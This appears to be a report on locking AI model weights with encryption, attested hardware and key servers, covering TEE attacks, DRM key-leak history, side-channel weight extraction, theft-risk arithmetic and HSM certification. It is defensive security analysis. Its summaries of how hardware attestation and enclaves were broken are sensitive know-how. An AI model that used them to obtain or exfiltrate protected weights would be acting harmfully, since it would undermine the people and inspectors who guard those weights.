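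### What the attacks broke

All of these attacks broke the CPU's protection.

| Attack | Access needed | What the attackers obtained | Equipment | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail on Intel, DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | CPU attestation key and secrets from enclaves | Under $1,000 | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail on AMD Zen 5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Keys from a protected virtual machine | Under $1,000 | Out of scope; no fix planned |
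| WireTap on Intel, DDR4 | Physical access | SGX attestation key | Under $1,000 | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, DDR4 | Physical access | Protected memory contents | Low-cost interposer | Out of scope |
| Shen and Qin on AMD Milan | Control of the host's software and firmware | Root seed, and so all of the chip's attestation keys | No special tools | No action necessary |

Researchers have found flaws in GPUs too. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) lists code injection, leaks through caches and electromagnetic signals, and poor isolation between users who share a GPU. But it is hard to find public evidence that anyone has extracted an identity key from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. An interposer made for ordinary memory modules also cannot reach the memory inside the H100's package, although NVIDIA's threat model does not cover attackers who open the package to probe it.

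This strengthens the case for designs in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, such as Huawei's Ascend prototypes. A forged CPU report would then not help a thief decrypt them. Their security would depend on the accelerator's own key. Nobody has published an extraction of that key, which could mean that it is well protected or that few people have tried.

### "Out of scope"

The manufacturers don't dispute the physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope.

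Asad and colleagues defend this position, arguing that the attacks confirm the decision to leave physical attack outside the threat model, since whoever hosts the hardware has to guard against it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly describes confidential cloud services as joint products of chip manufacturers and cloud operators. The manufacturer protects the customer from the operator's software, and the operator secures the building against people with interposers.

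This is a reasonable trade-off for a company renting servers from a large cloud provider, because a provider caught opening its customers' servers could lose business worth far more than the stolen data.

When an inspector suspects the host, a valid attestation is good evidence only if the inspector has other evidence that nobody tampered with the server. A state running a model in its own data centre has no cloud customers to lose and doesn't need to get past its own guards. Tampering by the host is therefore the attack the inspector has most reason to fear, and manufacturers don't claim to protect against it.

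The host may also doubt the manufacturer. Ritual's engineer speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of the chips they sell, and that a government could order them to hand them over. The engineer cites national security letters, which are secret US government demands for records, but offers no evidence that anyone has used one to obtain a chip's keys. There were over 11,000 such letters in 2023. A manufacturer could also certify a false key for a chip that doesn't exist. If another country's key server accepted any certified chip, the manufacturer's government could in principle use that key to unlock the country's model.

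### Lists, locations and endorsements

A list of approved individual chips protects against both fake chips and real ones in insecure places, such as secondhand servers in private hands. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to CPUs known to be in secure places. The manufacturer's certificate ties each signing key to one chip's identity, so an attacker who steals a key from an unlisted chip cannot use it to obtain secrets from the key server.

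The list doesn't protect the chips on it. A host can attack a listed server, and someone may have extracted a chip's key before the owner added the chip to the list. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) suggests resetting the chip's identity data on arrival, which is possible on Intel processors. Changing the identity data wouldn't help with a Milan processor whose root seed had leaked, because the seed is in its fuses.

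Several projects try to establish where a chip is. One of them, *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025), adds a signature from a second security component, certified by the cloud provider. The verifier checks that both signatures come from the same physical machine, so an attacker can't combine a report from a compromised server with credentials from a real data centre. The researchers built a working version on Google Cloud. But their design treats the provider as a disinterested third party with a reputation to protect. If the provider is the suspect, the verifier is relying on the suspect's own certification.

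*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a GPU without a manufacturer's key, by combining small differences in its timing with its network location. This might help find a chip that has moved, but it wouldn't reveal that somebody had brought an interposer to the chip.

*TEE Anchor* is simpler. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity of each CPU it manages, and the verifier compares this identity with the one in the attestation. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the comparison added about five milliseconds. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel offers a similar scheme for its processors, and AMD has one for cloud providers.

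Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. A suspected host could sign certificates for servers it had already broken into, but any organisation can issue the certificates, so an inspectorate could issue them instead after examining each server and recording its chips. The design covers only CPUs, so the inspectorate would need to extend it to GPUs, which have their own identities.

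The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which is separate from the paper by Rezabek and colleagues, already works somewhat like this. Independent organisations keep a joint register of chips and their locations, and a majority must approve each addition. The engineer at Ritual says that only its basic level, in which human witnesses confirm who controls the hardware, was operating in 2026, and that visiting every CPU doesn't scale. Scale may be less of an obstacle for an inspectorate with a few declared data centres. It would be harder to deal with tampering between visits, because a visit establishes only what the witness saw that day and the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes.

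### Seals and enclosures

The inspectorate could seal the servers to cover the time between visits. An interposer goes between the processor and its memory, so the seal would have to surround the whole circuit board.

A tamper-evident enclosure might reveal a break-in only after the host has taken the weights. It could still deter a state that cares about being caught, if inspectors check the enclosure often enough and the host can't pass the damage off as an accident.

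A self-erasing enclosure, like the PUF-based design in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, would be much better because it could act before the theft was complete. HSMs have used this approach for years, with some failures, but a server full of accelerators is harder to enclose because it is larger and hotter and needs more cables. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) considers a state that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession. It lists attacks with lasers, sudden voltage changes and ion beams that can edit a chip's circuits. Its suggested defences include secure enclosures and security circuits placed where they are hard to reach, such as inside a stack of memory chips. These are still proposals, so nobody should yet rely on them to stop a well-funded laboratory.

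Even a perfect enclosure would leave the network connection open, and Shen and Qin's attack requires only control of the server's software and firmware. An inspectorate would therefore have to exclude chips with known software flaws and restrict who could change the firmware.

Repairs would also take a lot of work. Intel requires at least eight memory modules in a server that uses its TEEs, so 1,250 servers would have at least 10,000 modules. If 1% of them failed each year, technicians would have to open a sealed server about twice a week. Each time, an inspector would need either to be present or to revoke the server's certificate before the repair and examine the machine again before it received another key.

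## What broken copy-protection keys show

Since 1997, film studios have sold encrypted films to customers who own the machines that decrypt them. A customer can take as long as necessary to open the player and study its software, just as a hostile host could with a server that runs a locked model. This kind of protection, known as digital rights management (DRM), is the longest public trial of encrypted content whose keys are stored in devices the adversary holds, and its record is poor.

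### DVDs and the Xing key

The studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) for DVDs in 1996 and began selling discs early the next year, according to the federal court ruling in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (S.D.N.Y. 2000). The *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement* (2001), by a computer scientist who testified for the defence in that case, explains the design. Title keys encrypted the film, and a disk key encrypted the title keys. Each disc carried 409 copies of the disk key, each encrypted with a different master key, which is an example of envelope encryption. Manufacturers put a master key into their players' chips or hid one in their software. Different products had different master keys, but copies of the same program shared one.

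In late September 1999, about two and a half years after DVD sales began, a 15-year-old Norwegian, Jon Johansen, and two online acquaintances reverse-engineered a licensed player. They wrote DeCSS, a program that copied films from DVDs in unencrypted form. John Hoy, president of the body that licensed CSS, the DVD encryption system, tested the program (*Reply Decl. of John J. Hoy*, 2000). DeCSS failed when he blocked the master key for Xing's software player, but worked when he blocked all the other keys instead. The key from that one PC program was therefore enough to decrypt the DVDs then on sale.

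The studios left the Xing key out of later discs, so Xing's player couldn't play new films with its old key. This remedy didn't last, because by the end of October Frank Stevenson had published one attack that recovered all the other master keys from a single known one within minutes, and another that needed no master key at all. In *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, Stevenson (1999) concluded that the films would have been exposed even if every player had kept its key perfectly safe in hardware.

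CSS used 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. Hoy blamed export laws that prohibited longer keys, while Touretzky also blamed flaws in the cipher. Locked weights would use AES, so neither problem applies to them. The Xing key is the more relevant failure, because the attackers took it from a player without breaking the cipher.

The studios also went to court, and the federal district court for the Southern District of New York held that posting DeCSS was illegal. In September 2001, more than a year after the ruling, Touretzky searched for css-auth, a similar program. Nine of the first 18 websites he found had copies, on servers in five countries.

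### High-definition discs and revocation

The designers of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, expected some keys to leak. *AACS*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), explains that every player except those on a blacklist can decrypt a new disc. The encrypted keys on each disc enforce the blacklist, so no connection to a server is needed.

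In a simplified version with eight players, each player holds four keys: one that all eight share, one that it shares with three others, one that it shares with one other, and one of its own. The first discs need only one entry in their key block, which is the disc's key encrypted with the key that all eight share. If somebody then extracts and publishes player 3's keys, the licensing authority replaces that entry on new discs with separate entries for players 5 to 8, players 1 and 2, and player 4. The other seven players can each open one of these entries, but player 3 and anyone who copied its keys can't open any. Every doubling of the number of players adds one entry, so excluding one player out of a billion takes about 30 entries. AACS uses a more compact version of the same idea.

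Old discs still have the old entry pressed into the plastic, so player 3's keys will always open them. A decrypted copy of a film plays without a key.

Within a year of this design's launch, attackers began publishing keys for individual films. In February 2007, someone using the name Arnezami published a "processing key", which players compute on the way to decrypting a disc. Because of a quirk in how the licensing authority had chosen these keys, the key apparently opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market, according to Princeton CITP. The technology news site CDRinfo quotes the authority confirming the leak. The first key belonging to a particular player appeared later that month.

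The authority, AACS LA, responded by expiring the keys of the affected PC programs and having their users download new ones. Slashdot's *First AACS Blu-Ray/HD-DVD Key Revoked* names one of these programs as WinDVD 8, whose publisher warned customers that they would be unable to play protected discs if they didn't update. The authority had promised manufacturers 90 days' notice before blacklisting a key. According to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), the first discs to exclude the leaked keys were therefore due in shops on 22 May, about three months after the leak. On 17 May, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its copying program to open those discs. It had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted the others.

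Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* gives a guess of three weeks for attackers to extract each new key. If they had no other key in reserve, new discs would be safe for those 21 days and then exposed for the 90 days before the next revocation took effect, so they would be protected about 19% of the time. With a key in reserve, as SlySoft had, new discs would have no protected period. The contest went on for years, and attackers found more keys in software updates and in the PlayStation 3's firmware, according to the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), which hosted a talk on the subject.

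### The master key for video cables

Intel developed HDCP to protect video on its way from a player to a screen. The two devices authenticate each other and encrypt the video sent between them, and a compromised device can be revoked, as the GNU Project's *UHD Blu-ray Denies Your Freedom* explains. Each device has its own set of keys, so anyone who extracted one set could imitate only that device. Revocation therefore had a better chance of working than it did with keys shared by every copy of a program.

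However, the first version of HDCP derived all these sets from one master key, which was supposed to stay with the licensing body. In September 2010, about ten years after the scheme's release, somebody published the master key anonymously, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Anyone could then make valid keys for devices that had never existed, so revoking individual devices became pointless. Cryptographers had warned in 2001 that the keys from about 40 devices would be enough to work out the master key, but it is not publicly known whether the leak happened that way or came from an insider.

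Intel threatened legal action against makers of unlicensed devices. A later version, HDCP 2, uses a different key system that the leak didn't affect, but it could protect only equipment that supported it.

In a scheme for locked weights, the key a manufacturer uses to certify its chips is equivalent to the master key. Modern digital signatures avoid the weakness the cryptographers found, because collecting keys from 40 or even 40,000 chips wouldn't reveal the manufacturer's key. Someone could still steal that key, or an insider could misuse it, which is one more reason to list approved chips individually.

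### Ultra HD Blu-ray and Intel's enclaves

The second version of AACS is the case closest to a locked model, because its PC player relied on a key server that checked attestations. This version arrived with Ultra HD Blu-ray in 2015, according to *Full AACSess*, a 2023 talk at CCC's 37C3 conference. The licensing authority kept the specification secret. The only licensed player on PCs was CyberLink's PowerDVD, which ran its decryption inside Intel's SGX enclaves. PowerDVD came without disc keys and had to download them from CyberLink's server, which first checked an SGX attestation.

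In 2022, seven years after the launch, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues reported in *SoK* that they had extracted these keys. They took the attestation key from a PC that lacked Intel's security fixes and was open to an already published attack. CyberLink's server then sent the disc keys to a program running outside any enclave. The researchers then played an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX. Someone may have done the same earlier without publishing it.

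Intel's attestation service had correctly marked the PC as out of date, but CyberLink's policy was to release the keys anyway, because refusing outdated PCs would have left many paying customers unable to watch their films. Fixes for SGX reach a PC through firmware updates, which each motherboard maker has to prepare and the owner usually has to install by hand. Van Schaik and colleagues studied six makers and six vulnerabilities and found that the typical maker took 52 days after disclosure to offer a fix for half its products. The medians ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 at Lenovo.

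Van Schaik and colleagues thought CyberLink would probably keep accepting unpatched machines. They advised the company to divide its users into small groups with separate keys, so that it could revoke one group's key without affecting everyone. This advice suggests that large numbers of users had been sharing keys. Intel had meanwhile dropped SGX from its 11th-generation Core processors, so PCs with newer chips can't play the discs.

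Keeping the design of the second version of AACS secret achieved little. Van Schaik and colleagues worked out how it operates and published a description. CyberLink had also shipped an unprotected file containing nearly all the same code, probably by accident. Publishing the code of a program that handles locked weights, as auditors would like, therefore gives up less secrecy than it might seem.

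| Scheme | Source of the exposed key | Who relied on it | What it opened | Age when broken | Result of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | A PC player program | All copies of that program | DVDs then on sale | About 2.5 years | New discs excluded the key, but attackers soon needed none |
| AACS | PC player programs | Copies of the same program | Discs then on sale | Under a year | New discs excluded the leaked keys, but SlySoft had another |
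| HDCP 1 | The licensing body's master key | Every device | Video between any two devices | About 10 years | Newer equipment got a new system |
| AACS, second version | SGX enclaves on PCs | Probably large groups of PowerDVD users | Ultra HD discs | 7 years | CyberLink probably kept accepting unpatched PCs |

### Where weights differ from films

A stolen model resembles a copied film in that one plaintext copy is enough to make any number of others. Pirates used a compression program called DivX to make films small enough to send over the Internet, much as a thief could quantize a model. But a film has to leave the protected device to be of any use, while a model's weights don't. Touretzky notes that the first programs for copying DVDs didn't decrypt anything. They recorded the pictures from the computer's video card while a licensed player did the decrypting, so no protection for the keys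 could have stopped them.

The best reason to expect locked weights to do better than DRM is that customers need only a model's answers, so the weights can stay inside the accelerator while the model is in use. An imitation trained on those answers is usually a weaker model, whereas anyone who records a film as it plays has a copy of the film.

Model weights are also easier to protect than DVDs because far fewer devices hold the keys. More than five million American households owned DVD players by August 2000. If each household had a one-in-a-million chance per year of extracting a key, the chance that at least one succeeded in a given year would be over 99%. With the same odds per server, the chance for the 1,250 servers in the earlier example would be about one in 800. A frontier model would attract far more capable attackers than a film does, so the chance per server would be higher than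 one in a million. These odds again assume an honest host.

Inspectors could visit those 1,250 servers, which would have been impossible with five million living rooms. They could also insist on strict standards for every approved machine. This matters because a key server that accepts three types of accelerator is only as safe as the weakest of them. The attackers in the CSS and Ultra HD cases went after whichever approved device was easiest to break, and found it on a PC.

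CyberLink's experience gives reason to doubt that operators would enforce such standards. A developer's engineers can install updates much faster than film fans can, but the developer would still lose capacity if its key server refused every machine with a known flaw until a fix arrived. For some flaws, including those behind TEE.fail, the manufacturer plans no fix. The developer would be most tempted to accept a vulnerable machine for a few more weeks when demand for the model was high, so an inspector should want someone who doesn't earn money from the model to make that decision.

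Revocation is probably less useful for weights than for films. A key server can react much faster than AACS LA could, because it can refuse a compromised accelerator's next request without waiting 90 days or pressing new discs. But a studio has new films to protect every month, each with a new disk key, while a developer has one very valuable file. If an attacker has extracted the data key from an approved accelerator and has a copy of the encrypted weights, removing that accelerator from the approved list protects only later models.

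Revocation also depends on discovering the theft. Film pirates usually publish what they take or sell tools based on it, and AACS includes traitor tracing, which helps the authority identify the compromised player from leaked key material. An intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet, as SlySoft did for a few months with its spare key.

The researchers who broke PowerDVD found the same problem in Secret Network, the blockchain whose master key Chuang and colleagues later extracted again. A flaw in Intel's processors became public on 9 August 2022, but the network kept admitting vulnerable machines until 4 October, 56 days later. Anyone who joined during that time received the master key inside an enclave and could extract it even years later. The network's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before October were potentially vulnerable.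 SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the researchers' own summary, notes that this estimate leaves out deliberately stealthy attackers, and that no one can be certain whether the attack had been tried before. The log of a locked model's key server could not show for certain whether anyone had tried such an attack either.

On balance, the history of DRM suggests that a lock will delay thieves and hosts, perhaps for years if the approved machines are few and well guarded. It offers almost no evidence about the third adversary, the owner, because the studios always had their own films in unencrypted form. No DRM scheme was designed to stop them from making copies or to make them prove that they hadn't.

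## How much a stolen copy is still worth

The lock's value to its owner depends on how much it lowers the chance that someone else gets a usable model. An estimate of that has to cover every route to the weights, including those that don't involve the encrypted file.

The table covers an owner who encrypts the finished model after training, runs it only on attested accelerators, and keeps the data key on a separate key server. "Closed" means a thief would have to break the encryption itself. "Narrowed" means the route still works but requires more skill, access or luck.

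| Route | Effect of the lock | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files | Narrowed | Keep the ciphertext and look for the key |
| Backups | Narrowed | Use any backup that predates the encryption |
| Network interception | Closed | Record encrypted weights and an encrypted key |
| Dishonest host | Narrowed | Open the server and attack its processor |
| Compromised key server | Untouched | Take the key and decrypt any copy of the file |
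| Insider who approves a leaking program | Untouched | Let an attested machine send out the weights |
| Plaintext from training | Untouched | Run it on any suitable chips |
| Extraction from a running chip | Narrowed | Measure the chip's signals or open its package |
| Theft of the whole approved machine | Narrowed | Request the key until the server refuses, or attack the chip at leisure |

Even the closed route depends on the protected program being written correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the program fails to validate certificates, an attacker on the network could intercept and alter its exchange with the key server, which they call potentially devastating.

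Encrypting the weights creates a new way to steal them, by breaking into the key server. The attacker still needs a copy of the encrypted file, but the owner may have guarded it less carefully because it was encrypted.

Hardware locking makes a stolen server worth less, because its accelerators lose the plaintext weights when the power goes off and the key server can refuse to give it the key once somebody reports the theft. A stolen edge device that derives the key from its own secret would keep running the model, so the thief could use that copy but not easily make more. Locking the weights does not stop a customer from training an imitation on the model's answers.

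### Adding up the routes

If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 minus the chance that they all fail:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the chance that someone gets a usable model by a particular route. Reliable figures are hard to find, so the values here are invented.

Suppose that, over a model's life, thieves have a 10% chance of stealing unlocked weights from storage, a 3% chance of finding plaintext left over from training, and a 2% chance of taking the weights from a running system. The chance that all three routes fail is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 85.6%, so the chance of theft is 14.4%.

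Suppose the owner locks the model. Thieves are just as likely to copy the stored files, but only one in ten of those who do also gets the key, so the 10% becomes 1%. The total is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 5.9%, which is 59% lower than without the lock. Most of the remaining risk comes from the other two routes, which the lock does not affect in this example. By themselves, they would give a total of 4.9%.

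The example slightly understates the lock's benefit, because a TEE would probably also make the running system harder to attack. If it halved the chance of a successful attack on that system from 2% to 1%, the total would fall from 5.9% to 4.9%.

An owner can also use the formula to decide what to do next. Protecting the key perfectly would lower the total from 5.9% to 4.9%. Destroying all the plaintext from training, without improving the key's protection, would lower it to 3.0%. With these numbers, the owner should work on the training servers before buying a better key server.

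An inspector who distrusts the owner would use very different numbers. With the earlier 30% chance of a hidden checkpoint, her total can't fall below 30%, however good the lock is. Evidence from people might lower her estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective and suited to checking many kinds of claims.

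### When one theft makes another likelier

Real routes are rarely independent, since an intelligence service that can break into a developer's storage can probably break into its training servers too. The chance that at least one route succeeds lies between the largest individual chance and the sum of them all. It equals the largest if the likeliest route would succeed whenever any other does, and the sum if no two routes would ever both succeed.

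In the example, this puts the risk at 10% to 15% before the lock and 3% to 6% after it. The lock removes 70% of it at the lower end and 60% at the upper end, so assuming independence makes fairly little difference here.

It matters much more if stealing the files makes a thief more likely to get the key. The 1% came from multiplying a 10% chance of stealing the files by a 10% chance of also getting the key. If the files and the key policy are in the same cloud account, one stolen administrator password could give access to both. If half of the thieves who copy the files also get the key, the stored-file route has a 5% chance of success, the total chance of success is 9.7%, and the lock removes only 33% of the risk.

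Thieves who learn that the stored files are encrypted may also turn to the training servers instead. If that doubled the chance of a theft there, the total would be 8.8%.

| Invented case | Stored files | Training plaintext | Running system | Total | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 10% | 3% | 2% | 14.4% | None |
| One file thief in ten gets the key | 1% | 3% | 2% | 5.9% | 59% |
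| No file thief gets the key | 0% | 3% | 2% | 4.9% | 66% |
| One in ten gets the key, and no training plaintext survives | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3.0% | 79% |
| Half of the file thieves get the key | 5% | 3% | 2% | 9.7% | 33% |
| One in ten gets the key, and thieves turn to the training servers | 1% | 6% | 2% | 8.8% | 39% |

The average also doesn't show which thieves get the key. Suppose nine of every ten file thieves are criminals who never get it, and the tenth is an intelligence service that always does. The lock then stops all the criminals but not the service, so an owner who mainly fears the service has little reason to take comfort from the 59%.

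### Reading weights from a running chip

The 2% figure for a running system is the hardest of these to judge. Since the 1990s, attackers have extracted cryptographic keys through side channels such as a chip's power use and radio emissions, but extracting a whole model is much harder.

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues simulated an attacker who could measure these signals without noise, which no real attacker can do. Copying an eight-layer image classifier well enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 measurements, and copying an 11-layer one took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by their count, even 200,000 weren't enough. The number of measurements needed grew exponentially with the number of layers. With realistic noise, extracting just the first layer took more than ten million measurements. All these models are tiny compared with a frontier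 model.

Attacks on real accelerators have also been small in scale. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes recovering weights from an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), this took about 15 million measurements over ten days, and the attacker needed physical access and knowledge of the model's architecture.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of attack to Tensor Cores, the GPU circuits that do most of the computation in large models. The attack targeted a two-layer network on another small Jetson board. The paper also reports emissions detected from a metre away and through glass while a desktop GPU ran a language model, but it describes this part as exploratory.

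Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need every weight. If a company has adapted an open model by changing a small subset of its weights, only that subset is secret. This shortcut wouldn't work on a frontier model that its developer has never released.

These results are reassuring about the weights but much less so about the key. In the same noise-free simulation, Qaiss and colleagues needed fewer than ten measurements to recover an AES key. A thief with the right equipment would therefore do better to extract the data key while an approved machine is decrypting the model, then use it to decrypt a stolen copy. Real encryption circuits may have countermeasures that the simulation left out. But the physical attacks on Intel and AMD servers mostly recovered keys, which suggests that the key is the easier target in practice too.

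Attackers have got further with TEEs on ordinary processors, though again with small models. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) generated substitutes for models protected by AMD's TEE, using only patterns in the encrypted memory. The substitutes had different weights but did the same job. Yuan and colleagues reported accuracies of 77% to 97% for the substitutes, compared with 90% to 98% for the original classifiers. In their detailed results, a single simple substitute sorted images into ten classes with only 68% to 73% accuracy, but a vote among 21 such substitutes raised this to between 91% and 94%.

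Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that HyperTheft is limited to AMD's processors and that a microcode patch can mitigate the leak. They say an attacker would need physical access to see the encrypted memory on Intel's processors. That requirement helps against a remote thief but not against a dishonest host, who already has the machine.

Intel's SGX enclaves have leaked in other ways. Park and colleagues recovered the architecture of protected models with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy, depending on the software library, but didn't recover the weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack that recovered weights with an average error below 1%, but only for the first layer of a small network.

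The attack that reached the largest models exploited a shortcut in the protection's design. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) studied schemes in which an unprotected GPU does most of the calculations on scrambled weights, while a TEE keeps the secret needed to unscramble them. To save time, the TEE reuses a small set of random numbers to disguise the data it sends to the GPU. Saini and colleagues exploited this reuse to recover the secrets of one layer of Llama-3-8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They report that the attack also scales to models with 405 billion weights.

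Saini and colleagues assumed the TEE was perfect, so their result doesn't apply to a model that stays entirely inside protected hardware. The result is still a good reason not to rely on this kind of partial protection to include accelerators that can't attest in a locking scheme.

None of these experiments extracted a model from a data-centre GPU in confidential mode. For now, a thief who wants a frontier model would probably find it easier to steal a key, bribe an administrator or look for an old checkpoint.

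### Keeping the ciphertext until a key leaks

A thief who has only the encrypted file can wait for the key, which might leak years later through a break-in at the key server or a newly discovered flaw in an approved chip.

Careless encryption could also make the wait unnecessary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that weights are large enough to exceed what some ciphers can safely encrypt with one key. AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, needs a fresh starting value, called a nonce, for every 69 GB or so, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 30 of them. If the software uses the same key and nonce for two files, anyone with both ciphertexts can work out which bits of the plaintexts differ, without the key. A thief who had one of the files in plaintext, perhaps an older version that had leaked, could reconstruct the corresponding parts of the other.

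If the encryption is sound, the value of stolen ciphertext depends on whether the key leaks before the model becomes obsolete. If the key leaks at a steady rate h and the model loses value at a steady rate d, the ciphertext is worth, on average, h ÷ (h + d) as much as plaintext stolen on the same day. With invented figures of a 10% yearly leak rate and a value that halves every year (d = 0.69), this fraction is about 13%. If the value takes three years to halve (d = 0.23), it is about 30%.

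The owner can reduce this further by destroying every copy of the key when it retires the model. If it did so after two years, the chance that the key had already leaked would be about 18%.

How quickly a stolen model loses value depends on what the thief wants, and evidence on this is hard to find. A rival company gains little from a model that its own products have overtaken. But a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon will still be able to do so in five years, when it will probably be cheaper to run. It would add less danger only if equally capable models had become freely available or defences had improved.

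An international agreement could keep a stolen copy valuable for much longer. If states agreed to stop training more powerful models, the locked ones would stay near the frontier while the agreement held. With a 10% yearly leak rate, a thief would wait ten years on average for the key, but the file might still be worth nearly as much as when it was stolen. A lock that lasts long enough for a company that releases a new model every few months could therefore fail far too early for a treaty.

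## Keeping the keys in certified hardware modules

If a model is locked to support a treaty, its wrapping key might have to stay secret for a decade. An ordinary server is a poor place for such a key, because an administrator can copy any file on it. Banks and certificate authorities keep their most important keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), and the model's owner could keep the wrapping key in one too. An inspector would then want evidence that the key was created inside the HSM and has never left it.

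### How a module creates a key

To create a new wrapping key, a developer's staff log in to the HSM, often with smart cards, and send a command to generate a 256-bit key. The HSM draws random bits from a physical noise source, such as electrical noise in a circuit, and stores the resulting key. The staff get back only a handle, a reference number they can use in later commands.

The command also sets the key's attributes, which control what the HSM may do with it. Many HSMs use the attributes in PKCS#11, an industry standard for communicating with them. To make a key non-exportable, the staff mark it "sensitive", so that it can't leave in plaintext. They also set "extractable" to false, so that the ordinary export command won't release it in encrypted form either. Nobody can reverse these settings later.

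The HSM sets two more attributes itself. "Local" is true only if the key originated in the device, and "never-extractable" is true only if the key has never been extractable. These matter to an inspector because an owner could generate a key on a laptop, keep a copy, import the key into the HSM and then mark it non-extractable. The "extractable" setting would not reveal the import, but the other two attributes would both be false.

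Other attributes list the key's permitted uses. A wrapping key should only be able to wrap and unwrap other keys. If it can also decrypt ordinary data, anyone with permission to use it can submit the wrapped data key as ordinary ciphertext and get the data key back in plaintext.

### What certification covers

The usual certificate for an HSM is FIPS 140-3, from the American standards agency NIST. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* explains that an accredited laboratory tests the device and sends the results to a joint American and Canadian programme, which reviews them and lists the device in a public database. The requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, so a state that distrusted an American certificate could have its own laboratory test the device against the same requirements.

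There are four levels. The table draws on a summary by atsec (2019), a company that tests security products.

| Level | Physical protection | Attacks through signals such as power use | Keys that people enter or remove by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | Maker documents its defences | May be in plaintext |
| 2 | Opaque cover that shows tampering | Maker documents its defences | May be in plaintext |
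| 3 | Strong enclosure; the device responds if someone opens a cover or door | Laboratory tests the defences | Encrypted, split into parts or sent over a trusted channel |
| 4 | Detection all round the device, and defences against deliberately induced faults | Laboratory tests the defences | As at level 3 |

The last column shows that a module can be certified even at level 4 and still allow keys to leave. The owner decides whether to allow export, which must then follow the standard's rules.

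The rules for attacks such as measuring a device's power use are the least settled. In November 2025, NIST still listed a 2021 revision of its test metrics for these attacks as a draft. An inspector should check whether a device's certificate covers them at all.

The standard is also designed for fairly modest adversaries. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples, and applies to sensitive but unclassified information. A state laboratory that can spend months on an HSM in its own building is a much stronger opponent. NIST states that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and makes the operator responsible for judging whether the protection is good enough. That is sensible when the operator wants to protect the key, but an inspector may suspect that the operator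 wants to copy it.

Random numbers are another concern for the inspector, because an owner who could make the noise source predictable could work out the key elsewhere without exporting it. Noise sources can behave differently when the temperature or voltage changes. NIST will require physical noise sources to be evaluated under several operating conditions after 31 December 2026, according to its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a log of changes to the testing guidance. Until then, NIST only strongly recommends this evaluation, so a device with an older certificate may not have had it.

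Certificates also expire. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page in 2020, new certificates lasted five years. NIST planned to move the remaining certificates issued under the older FIPS 140-2 standard to a historical list on 21 September 2026, and it advises agencies not to use that list when buying equipment. An inspector would then have less reason to accept the older devices for a new agreement, even though the move doesn't make them weaker.

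### Reports that an outsider can read

An inspector can't see a key's attributes by looking at the HSM. Several makers' devices can sign a report about a key, but each maker uses its own format. *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules* (Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format, so that one auditor could read reports from any maker's device. The July 2026 version is an unfinished draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards. Birkholz, Fiset and colleagues counted ten opened issues and 34 closed ones in slides for an IETF meeting in Shenzhen.

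To get a report, the inspector gives the owner's staff a random number as a challenge, much as a key server does with an accelerator. The staff put the number in a request listing the information they want from the HSM. The HSM collects that information, adds the random number, and signs the result with a key it uses only for attestation. The staff then pass the report to the inspector, who checks the signature.

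A report can include the device's model, serial number, firmware version, debugging status and number of restarts. For individual keys, it can list the four attributes above and the permitted uses. But very little of this is required. One sample in the draft describes an imaginary HSM-9000 from Acme Corp, running in FIPS mode at level 3, that last restarted one day earlier. An inspector would learn almost nothing useful from this sample, because it omits the serial number and firmware version and doesn't describe any keys.

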